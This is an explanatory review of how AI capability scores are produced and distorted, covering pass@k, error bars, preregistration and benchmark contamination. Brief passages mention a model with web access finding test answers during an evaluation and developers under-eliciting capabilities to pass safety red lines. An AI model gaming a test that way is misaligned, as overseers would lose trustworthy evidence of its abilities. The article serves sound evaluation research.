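# Preregistration, contamination control and budget matching in AI capability evaluations: what good practice requires and how far it is followed

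## What does an AI capability score depend on?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, grade its answers and report a score, usually the percentage of tasks it solved. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different people can test different systems on the same material. Benchmarks exist for school mathematics, graduate science, software repair, computer intrusion and many other skills.

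Developers publish many of their scores in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and results. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), for example, covers chemical and biological risks, automated AI research, cyberattack skills and safeguards against misuse. Government institutes and independent research groups also run evaluations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

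Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because anyone who treats it as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what that capability is and how it shows up in a test. The score also depends on practical choices, which are easiest to see by following a single task.

### One task, from question to score

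*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Harder benchmarks have since replaced HumanEval, but its tasks are small enough to follow by hand. One asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions. Positions start at zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12.

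Evaluators call a single task an item. Here the item consists of this description, a few worked examples and some unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and check the output. The model is not given these tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem.

The model does see the prompt, which Chen and colleagues built from a header, the first line of the function and the description. Another evaluator might word the prompt differently, even for a simpler kind of test. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI compared four public software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The packages had four different prompts and three different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When Epoch AI varied the prompt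 and temperature for one open model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance alone could explain a difference of that size, because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

The model reads the prompt and writes its answer in tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning first. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, and evaluators often count it in tokens or dollars. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, an answer of 50,000 tokens costs $2, and running 500 such items once costs $1,000. Evaluators can usually set how much reasoning the model does, but the setting does not always reach the model. Epoch AI found that one hosting company did not receive the correct setting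 from the intermediary service that passed on the requests, so the model scored the same at all three levels of effort.

Codex wrote its function in one go. For longer programming tasks today, evaluators normally place the model in a scaffold, software that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. An agent can run its code, read the error message and revise the code before submitting it. It also needs a working computer environment, and faults in that environment can lower the model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic found that infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

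Elicitation means adjusting prompts, settings and scaffold to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

The score also depends on how answers are graded. On HumanEval, an answer counts as correct only if it passes every unit test. For multiple-choice questions, a short program finds the chosen letter in the model's answer. A human expert or a second language model marks open-ended answers against a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark. All of these methods can make mistakes. For example, unit tests can miss a bug, and the letter-finding program can overlook a correct answer in an unexpected format. Each item is scored 1 or 0, and the accuracy in the system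 card is the average over all items.

### One try or many

Codex's answers to the same problem could vary between tries. On the odd-numbers task, a single try succeeded about 17% of the time, so its score on that item depended on how many tries it had. Pass@1 is the rate of success on one try, and pass@k is the rate of at least one success in k tries. Chen and colleagues report that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one try per problem and 70.2% with 100, using the same model, items and grader.

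If a model succeeds on an item with probability p, and its tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Applied to three HumanEval tasks for which Chen and colleagues give Codex's success rate on one try, the formula yields the following:

| Task | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
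| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Undo a code that rotates letters in groups of three | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Going from one try to 100 adds only about 10 points on the easy task, and far more on the two harder ones.

The probability p that a single try is correct is unknown in practice, so Chen and colleagues had the model make n = 200 tries at each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. The fraction is the chance that k tries picked at random from the 200 include no correct one. If one of the 200 tries was correct and k is 100, a random half of the tries includes it half the time, so the estimate is 50%. Substituting c/n for p in the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a biased estimate, which here is 39%. Both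 formulas require every try to be a fresh draw from the model on the same prompt, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls critical. An agent that reads the error from its first try before making its second violates this assumption.

Pass@k is also limited in practice because someone has to recognise the correct answer among the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests.

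### What the margin of error covers

A score from a limited number of items is partly luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way of measuring how much. For an accuracy p on n items, with one right-or-wrong mark per item, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Take a model that solves 80% of 500 items. The product 0.8 × 0.2 is 0.16, dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The interval is then about plus or minus 3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving it would take four times as many items.

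Comparisons between models are even less certain, because both scores have an error. Two models scoring near 80% on 500 items each must differ by about 5 points before this simple method can distinguish the difference from chance, although comparing them item by item usually reduces that margin. *evalci* (2026) points out that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand items. Many published scores nevertheless have no error bar.

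The formula treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population. The interval of 3.5 points applies to generalized accuracy. For a reader who cares only about the 500 items, uncertainty comes from how consistently the model answers them, not from which items were sampled.

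So the interval describes how far the score might move if the evaluators drew another 500 items from the same source and did everything else in the same way. It does not cover mistakes in everything else. Suppose that the model's true accuracy on one try is 75%. It could still score 80% for any of these reasons:

- The evaluators tried several prompts or grading rules on the 500 items and reported the combination with the highest score. Preregistration guards against this: the evaluators record the question, method and analysis, with a date that others can check, before they know the results.
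- The model had met 100 of the items, with their answers, in its training data. It got all of those right and 75% of the other 400, which makes 400 out of 500. Such exposure is called contamination, and contamination control means keeping test items away from models and checking for items that have leaked.
- The model had a second try at each item it missed, and solved a fifth of them. A rival with only one try would look weaker without being so, which is why a fair comparison uses a matched budget, the same limit on tokens, money, time or attempts for every system.
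- The grader accepted one wrong answer in five. Holistic scoring, which grades a whole piece of work on everything that makes it usable, catches work that satisfies an automatic check and is still no good.

In each case the formula gives the same 3.5 points, and the interval excludes the true figure of 75%. Outsiders cannot detect the problem from the published number alone. They can find it only if the evaluators disclose their scaffold and settings, or if independent people repeat the evaluation, which is called replication.

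### Three aims that need different protocols

Some of these choices are errors only for certain purposes. Giving a model 100 tries is unfair when comparing it with a model that gets one, but reasonable when testing whether it can solve a problem at all. Chen and colleagues published three valid scores for Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, on the same 164 problems, each measuring something different. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one try each, and 77.5% with 100 tries and the unit tests to pick out a correct answer. A user without the tests, who took whichever of the 100 answers the model rated most probable, would have got a working function for 44.5% of the problems.

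Comparing models requires equal conditions. *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (institutes in nine countries and the European Union), states that grading should always be the same for every model. It treats the use of identical prompts as a matter of judgement, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. For comparing agents, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough, and warns that building a special one for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test. Standardisation does mean that some models will do worse than they could.

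Safety testing usually aims to find the most a model can do, because the concern is what a skilled and determined attacker could get out of it. The methods in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* include better prompts, extra training, scaffolds and breaking the model's safeguards, but the institute still thought it was a long way from being able to claim that it had found the most a model could do. Evaluators who improve their prompts on the same items that they later report fit the prompts to those items and overestimate the model.

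The usual remedy is to split the benchmark. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and a held-out 20–30% used only for the final reported measurement. The final score is less precise because it rests on fewer items. A 500-item benchmark leaves 100 to 150 for the final score, so at 80% accuracy the margin of error grows from 3.5 points to between 6.4 and 7.8. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning.

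Predicting what happens in practice is the hardest of the three. The test should then resemble real use, with the prompts that ordinary users write and a budget that they would pay. Automated tests alone are a poor guide to this. The AI Security Institute says that its own do not mirror real-world usage and that nobody should draw strong claims from them in isolation. A more direct method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, for instance with only an internet search. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes such studies as treating the system's help as an "intervention" whose effect must be measured, like a drug in a medical trial. Uplift studies take time and careful design, so evaluators can't run them for every skill. Official guidance on them is very new. NIST opened a first draft of *Towards Best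 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on November 24, 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

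## What does preregistration fix in advance, and is it used?

Preregistration commits evaluators to a plan before they know the results. Researchers usually enter the plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which adds the date, and then follow it as closely as they can. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, note that unforeseen circumstances usually force some changes. These are acceptable if the final report describes them and gives the reasons. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

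### From clinical trials to psychology

Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s to help recruit participants. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice to parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a model in which experimenters stated their hypotheses and outlined their experiments before starting. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research on people, later required doctors to enter every clinical study in a public database before recruiting the first participant. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries.

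Psychologists adopted preregistration after what they call the replication crisis. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would rarely produce), compared with 36% of the repeats. The effects in the repeats were about half as large. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) attributes the crisis largely to flexible choices that researchers did not disclose, such as which participants to exclude and when to stop collecting data. Trying out such choices until a result becomes significant is called p-hacking. Inventing a hypothesis to fit the results and presenting it as a prediction is called HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

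Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selection, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

A preregistered plan separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that might be worth testing. Suppose evaluators run a model on a science benchmark and it scores low in organic chemistry. With twenty subjects, one or two will probably look weak by chance, so the observation is exploratory. If the evaluators then write down the prediction, collect new chemistry questions and test the model again, the second test is confirmatory. The boundary is not always clear. Søgaard and colleagues point out that a researcher who finds a pattern can search the literature for an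 old hypothesis that fits it and present the finding as a test of that hypothesis.

### How much can selection add to a score?

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under any prompt and settings, and evaluators test it on 200 items. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The evaluators try 20 combinations of prompt and settings and report only the best result.

If the errors of the 20 scores are independent and approximately normal, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, above the true figure of 50%. The evaluators will therefore typically report between 56% and 57%. In roughly two out of five such searches, the usual 95% confidence interval around the reported score will exclude the true figure.

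The errors would be independent if each configuration had its own random sample of items, but normally all 20 are tested on the same 200. If that sample happens to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help one configuration beat the others. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations contributes to the excess. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

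| Configurations tried | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

Even 3 points could put a model ahead of an equally good rival whose evaluators tried only one configuration. Some prompts are better than others, so part of the winning configuration's lead may be real, but evaluators cannot tell how much from the winning score alone. They can remove the excess by naming one configuration in advance, committing to report all 20, or rerunning the winning configuration on new test items.

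### Vaccaro's catalogue and simulation

Vaccaro's paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, concerns behavioural experiments. In these, researchers treat language models as participants and study how they play economic games, respond to moral dilemmas or negotiate. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that such researchers could adjust after seeing results:

| Stage | Choices open to the researcher |
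|---|---|
| Model | Family; version; settings such as temperature; inference budget; fine-tuned or base model |
| Scaffold | Memory; tools and working environment; placing of instructions; number and roles of agents; timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt | Wording; worked examples; length of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks; individual items or scenarios; number of samples per condition |
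| Handling of answers | Parsing; refusals; what counts as valid; retries |
| Analysis | Definition of the outcome; averaging; statistical test; adjustment for other variables; number of metrics tried; removal of outliers |
| Reporting | Leaving out models or conditions; HARKing; leaving out pilot studies |

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number given beforehand (the anchor). The simulation used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two outlier rules, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, on which 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

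The results ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, well beyond the human range. A researcher could have picked specifications to support human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could also have reported "consistent" anchoring in three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring. Each specification used a single question, whereas most studies would average over several, so the range probably overstates how much the choice of specification could change a typical published result.

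### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for these experiments. Most of its fields would suit capability tests with little change:

| Field | What researchers record | Use in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and settings; access date for a hosted model, file fingerprint for a downloadable one | The same |
| Prompts | Full text, including system messages and worked examples | The same, or a rule for adapting the prompt to each model |
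| Budget | Maximum tokens, time limits and retries | The same, plus the number of tries per item |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refused, blocked or malformed answers | The same |
| Pilot history | Number of prompt versions, models already tried, and any influence on the hypotheses | The same, plus any earlier runs on the test items |
| Decision rule | Main outcome, statistical test, and significance threshold or minimum effect | Usually a metric with its margin of error, or a pass mark |
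| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt or setting to vary, with a promise to report them all | The same |

Exclusion rules can change a score by several percentage points. If a model answers 100 of 200 items correctly and refuses 20, it scores 50% when refusals count as failures and 55.6% when evaluators drop them.

The decision rule needs the most adaptation, because behavioural experiments usually test for an effect, while capability tests usually estimate a level. Vaccaro notes that researchers can preregister metrics, estimates and thresholds just as well as significance tests. The plan for a capability test should also fix the benchmark version, the scaffold, the contamination check and, if a language model does the grading, that model's version and prompt.

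Researchers using the template also declare that they have not begun collecting data. The declaration makes a false claim riskier for their reputation, though it cannot prevent one.

### Making the commitment checkable

An ordinary preregistration is dated but not reviewed. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. If they accept it, the journal guarantees publication whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The guarantee removes the incentive to find a positive result, and reviewers can correct a bad design before anyone spends money on it. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports. Two machine learning conferences held workshops on preregistration, in 2019 and 2021, but Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign by 2023 that these had changed practice.

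Evaluators who want to keep a plan private until after the test can publish a cryptographic hash of it beforehand. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Once the evaluators publish the plan, anyone can check that it matches the hash. An independent service has to timestamp the hash, because the hash doesn't show when it was made.

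PRML, an open-source format from the Estonian company Falsify, combines these steps. Evaluators put nine fields, including the threshold, metric, dataset and random seed, in a file, hash it and obtain an outside timestamp. According to the developer's funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, PRML can show that the threshold was set before the run, but it does not show that the result is correct, and it cannot yet tie the plan to evidence from the run itself. An evaluator could also timestamp ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, unless all the commitments go into a public register under the evaluator's name.

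*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for evaluations as a whole: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. Evaluators submit a time-stamped plan at the end of the third phase and a final report explaining every departure from it at the end of the sixth. They can publish the plan or share it only with a trusted third party, an option that matters for tests of dangerous capabilities.

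Carro and colleagues consider the protocol most useful when others will rely on the results as evidence, for instance in an audit. They advise against it for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. They give six worked examples to show how to fill in the documents. Five apply the protocol to existing studies and one is hypothetical, so none is a real preregistration.

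Some safety proposals fix the consequence of a result in advance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, discuss capability thresholds, or "red lines", at which a developer must stop. They mainly propose that developers also publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that evaluators brought out the model's full ability. A threshold alone doesn't fix how the test is run. If a developer must stop when a model solves 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, it can still influence the outcome through the scaffold, the token limit and the number of tries.

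Evaluators can also commit to a forecast. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests that a regulator describe new tests to a developer and ask it to predict, without running them, which ones its model will pass. A developer whose yes-or-no predictions are little better than chance probably does not understand how its earlier results generalise. Chan is unsure whether this is worthwhile, because running more tests might be as informative.

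### Objections and replies

Many evaluators would object that elicitation needs iteration, because nobody can know the best prompt or scaffold for a new model before working with it. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues, say that the most important hypotheses in their own applied research "could never have been formulated ahead of time".

A plan can, however, include the iteration. Vaccaro's template allows staged designs with rules such as using harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. In a capability test, evaluators could set a time or money budget for tuning, freeze the configuration and only then open the held-out items.

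Preregistration matters more for a claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task than for a claim that it can. If evaluators find a prompt that makes the model complete the task, and it works again when they repeat the test, the model has the capability, even if the search was unplanned. A claim that the model cannot do the task depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get it to succeed. A developer that wants to release the model has a reason to stop trying early, so there is a strong case for fixing the elicitation effort in advance.

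Preregistration is also difficult because models change quickly, so a plan for one version may soon be out of date. Researchers can also try out analyses on a released model before they register anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. They cannot tune the method to that model because it does not exist when they register. Among the models in the study, the average wait for the next release was about two weeks.

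Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations on models from four companies and counted a false finding if a configuration labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of cases. These false findings did not recur with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

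Chance may account for much of the diary result. With 100 pairs of days, random guessing scores at least 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky score would fail to recur about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. The result is therefore weak evidence that a prompt which really biases one model will leave the next unaffected. This doesn't count against the protocol, which is partly meant to filter out lucky results. The study also concerns language models as tools for analysing data, but capability evaluators could borrow its method by registering a test before a new model is ready.

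Preregistration is still useful for benchmarks, although they already fix the test. Vaccaro partly accepts that a fixed test makes preregistration unnecessary, and rates traditional benchmarks as less open to manipulation than behavioural experiments because the test set and metric are standard. But a benchmark rarely fixes the prompt, token limit, scaffold or number of tries, and developers can still choose which benchmarks to report. Carro and colleagues find that large developers disclose very little in recent system cards about why they include particular benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out.

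A related argument is that anyone can cheaply repeat an AI experiment if the researchers publish their code. The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier for researchers to try many configurations without disclosing them. Published code lets others reproduce the best-performing configuration, but it doesn't show which ones the researchers tried and discarded.

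Plans can also be vague, or written after the experiments have begun. Søgaard and colleagues cite research showing that preregistration leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher could register several plans, or "preregister" a finished study. Precise fields make plans less vague, and a disclosed pilot history lets readers see how much searching came before the plan. Late plans are harder to prevent, because a timestamp shows that a plan existed by a certain date but not that the experiments had yet to begin. Reviewing the plan discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that are impossible once the study is finished.

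### The debate in language research

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for preregistration in NLP in 2021 and proposed separate lists of questions for different kinds of paper. For an experiment, researchers would state their hypotheses, measures, parameter settings, data, data splits and analysis plan. For an error analysis, they would state which errors they expected and how they would choose outputs to examine. Researchers who worried that rivals would take their ideas could keep the plan private until they had finished.

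Søgaard and colleagues answered in 2023 with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, which covers both sides but gives more weight to the drawbacks. One concern is that preregistration would favour safe hypotheses over open-ended exploration, especially if reviewers came to treat it as a sign of quality. Another is that researchers might rush to register ideas to claim them, and that making a prediction public could make them more eager to prove it right.

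They also argue that negative findings are harder to establish than positive ones. One successful experiment can show that a technique sometimes helps. To show that it never helps, researchers would have to try every version on every dataset, and preregistration does not make that easier. Safety evaluators face the same problem when they try to show that a model lacks a capability.

Søgaard and colleagues end their dialogue with a compromise that would require preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where society can tolerate little risk of error, such as medical or legal decision support. Elsewhere, they argue, mistakes mainly waste computing power and working hours, and open publication corrects them quickly. By that standard, preregistration suits a test that helps decide whether a company can safely release a powerful model, but not a weekly leaderboard update.

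### Preregistered evaluations in practice

Several AI studies from 2026 had preregistered plans, most of them specific. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five trials per model in each of its physical frameworks. The researchers fixed the full evaluation specification before generating any data, and their software stopped if a provider returned a different model version. If they later found a flaw in a criterion, they left the original file unchanged. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, came with 15 preregistration documents covering the test situations, the wording and the analysis.

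The evidence for when each plan was fixed varied in strength. The physics study relied on the change history in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files. This is weaker evidence than a date from an outside registry, because whoever controls a Git repository can rewrite its history. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compared human-written prompts with prompts found by automatic search, put the plan for its fourth study on OSF. *ContextEcho* marked 13 of its 15 documents as locked on particular dates in April 2026, but the other two were still unsigned drafts. The bibliometric audit *Frontier Lag* (2026) stated only that it was registered before the paper was posted.

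Some researchers had seen part of their data before they finalized their plans. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested whether models do better on benchmarks when they write out their reasoning. The researchers registered their four hypotheses on OSF on May 9 and disclosed in the registration that they already knew one model's overall accuracy on two of the benchmarks but had not yet done the detailed analysis. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation rules can reorder models, disclosed in its plan that 3 of the 13 training runs in one experiment came before the plan was final. These disclosures let readers decide how much weight to give the earlier results.

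By their own accounts, the researchers largely kept to their plans and reported unfavorable results. The chain-of-thought study reported missing one numerical target. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), an audit of how evaluations are reported, reported that the second of its three hypotheses had failed outright. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* allowed one change of graphics card and driver before a certain point, and the researchers made that change.

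Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, and ran it on Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false findings with the previous model, GPT-5.4, but six of them did not with Grok. GPT-5.4 was missing from the registered list of earlier models because it was so new, and the researchers disclosed that they had added it. Their published results show that the addition did not make the outcome look better. With GPT-5.3 Chat, the last model on the registered list, there would have been five false findings, none of which recurred with Grok.

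These examples probably give too favourable a picture, because they leave out researchers who abandoned a plan without saying so. They also come from research papers, not from developers' system cards. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, has said it uses preregistration.

None of these works counts how many capability evaluations are preregistered, and the nearest figures measure other things. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared their own plans. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of 635 benchmarks in which the field for a preregistration link was filled in 0.0% of cases. Evaluations may still have been preregistered, because the database draws on existing documentation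 of benchmarks and results, which may have no place for such a link, and a plan would normally belong to a particular study rather than a benchmark.

The developer of PRML looked for published pass thresholds, a simpler requirement than preregistration, in 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme for testing AI applications. Participants had been asked in writing to publish these thresholds. By the developer's count, a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three reports, and only one gave an explicit number.

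## How do test answers reach a model, and how much do they raise its score?

Preregistration does not help if the model has had access to the test answers, which can happen during training or during the test itself. Training normally has two stages, and test material can enter at either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns from smaller sets of worked examples and practice tasks.

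### Routes into a model

The simplest route is through training text, which developers collect automatically from the web. Benchmark authors often publish their items there, on sites that host code and datasets, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI reported no contamination for GPT-4 on a set of problems from the programming site Codeforces. Others later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Evaluators can also leak a test by running it on a company's model, because this sends the questions to the company, which may store them and later train on them.

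Some test material is older than the benchmark that uses it. SQuAD, a reading test, bases its questions on Wikipedia articles, so a model can learn the passages even if it never sees the questions.

People also reword test questions, translate them and discuss the solutions online. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions can stay in the training data after developers have removed exact copies. A translation may reveal the answer without sharing any words with the original.

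Test answers can also reach a model less directly, through synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If a model has seen a test, its output can contain the answers, and a model trained on that output can learn them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists training on synthetic data among the ways that even restricted-access benchmarks leak.

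Developers can also tune a model on tasks that resemble the test without using any test item. Some benchmarks come with a training set for this purpose. This tuning gives the model an advantage over an equally able model that has not been trained on the format, though it is not contamination in the strict sense.

Finally, a model with web access or a computer environment can find the answers while it is taking the test.

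### What a leak adds to the score

Suppose that a share c of the test items is contaminated, and that the model's accuracy is a on the clean items and b on the contaminated ones. Then

reported score = (1 − c)a + cb

If 20% of test items are contaminated (c = 0.2) and a model's accuracy is 60% on clean items (a = 0.60) and 95% on contaminated ones (b = 0.95), the clean items contribute 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 to the score and the contaminated ones 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The reported score is 0.67, which is 7 percentage points above the accuracy on clean items. In general the difference is c(b − a), so the contaminated share alone is not enough to calculate how much a score is inflated. With the same 20% share but b = 0.62, the difference would be 0.4 points.

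Treating this difference as the effect of the leak assumes that the contaminated items are as hard as the others. If they are easier, and the model would have solved 70% of them anyway, the leak added only 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 5 points. The calculation also assumes that seeing the contaminated items does not help the model with the rest.

### Training on the test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by putting a test into the training data themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They used MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark with 5,000 test problems, for which the model writes out a solution. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of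 the whole test set, mixed with ordinary web text.

Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had not been trained on it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. They fell back to almost zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned the mathematics.

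A hundred copies make up about 2% of all the text on which the largest of these models trained, far more than a few stray web pages would contribute to a commercial model. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and the thresholds may be different for larger ones. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies.

Even a single copy made almost all the models better at predicting the text of the official solutions than any amount of training on clean text would have, by the researchers' estimate. The models could not yet use this to produce correct answers, because writing out a memorised solution means getting a long series of tokens right. If a model has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it will reproduce a 20-token solution 82% of the time but a 200-token solution only 13% of the time.

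Randomness in sampling makes such slips more likely. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Multiple-choice tests need much less memorisation, because the model only has to find the right option more probable than the others. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, added questions from seven such benchmarks to the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Accuracy rose after only four copies:

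| Parameters | Questions not in the training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

### Why exposure does not always raise a score

Models can forget test questions they saw in training. Bordt and colleagues trained the models in the table on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio popularised by DeepMind's Chinchilla model, but developers now train most models on many times more. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues added the test questions early in a long training run and then continued with fresh text. After about 100 more tokens per parameter, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

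The same happened in OLMo-7B, a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of the test questions raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. Models probably forget less of what leaks in during post-training, because they train on less new text afterwards.

A model may also be able to solve the leaked items without help. The best-known evidence comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a new version of GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. Human writers produced the 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new test was no harder.

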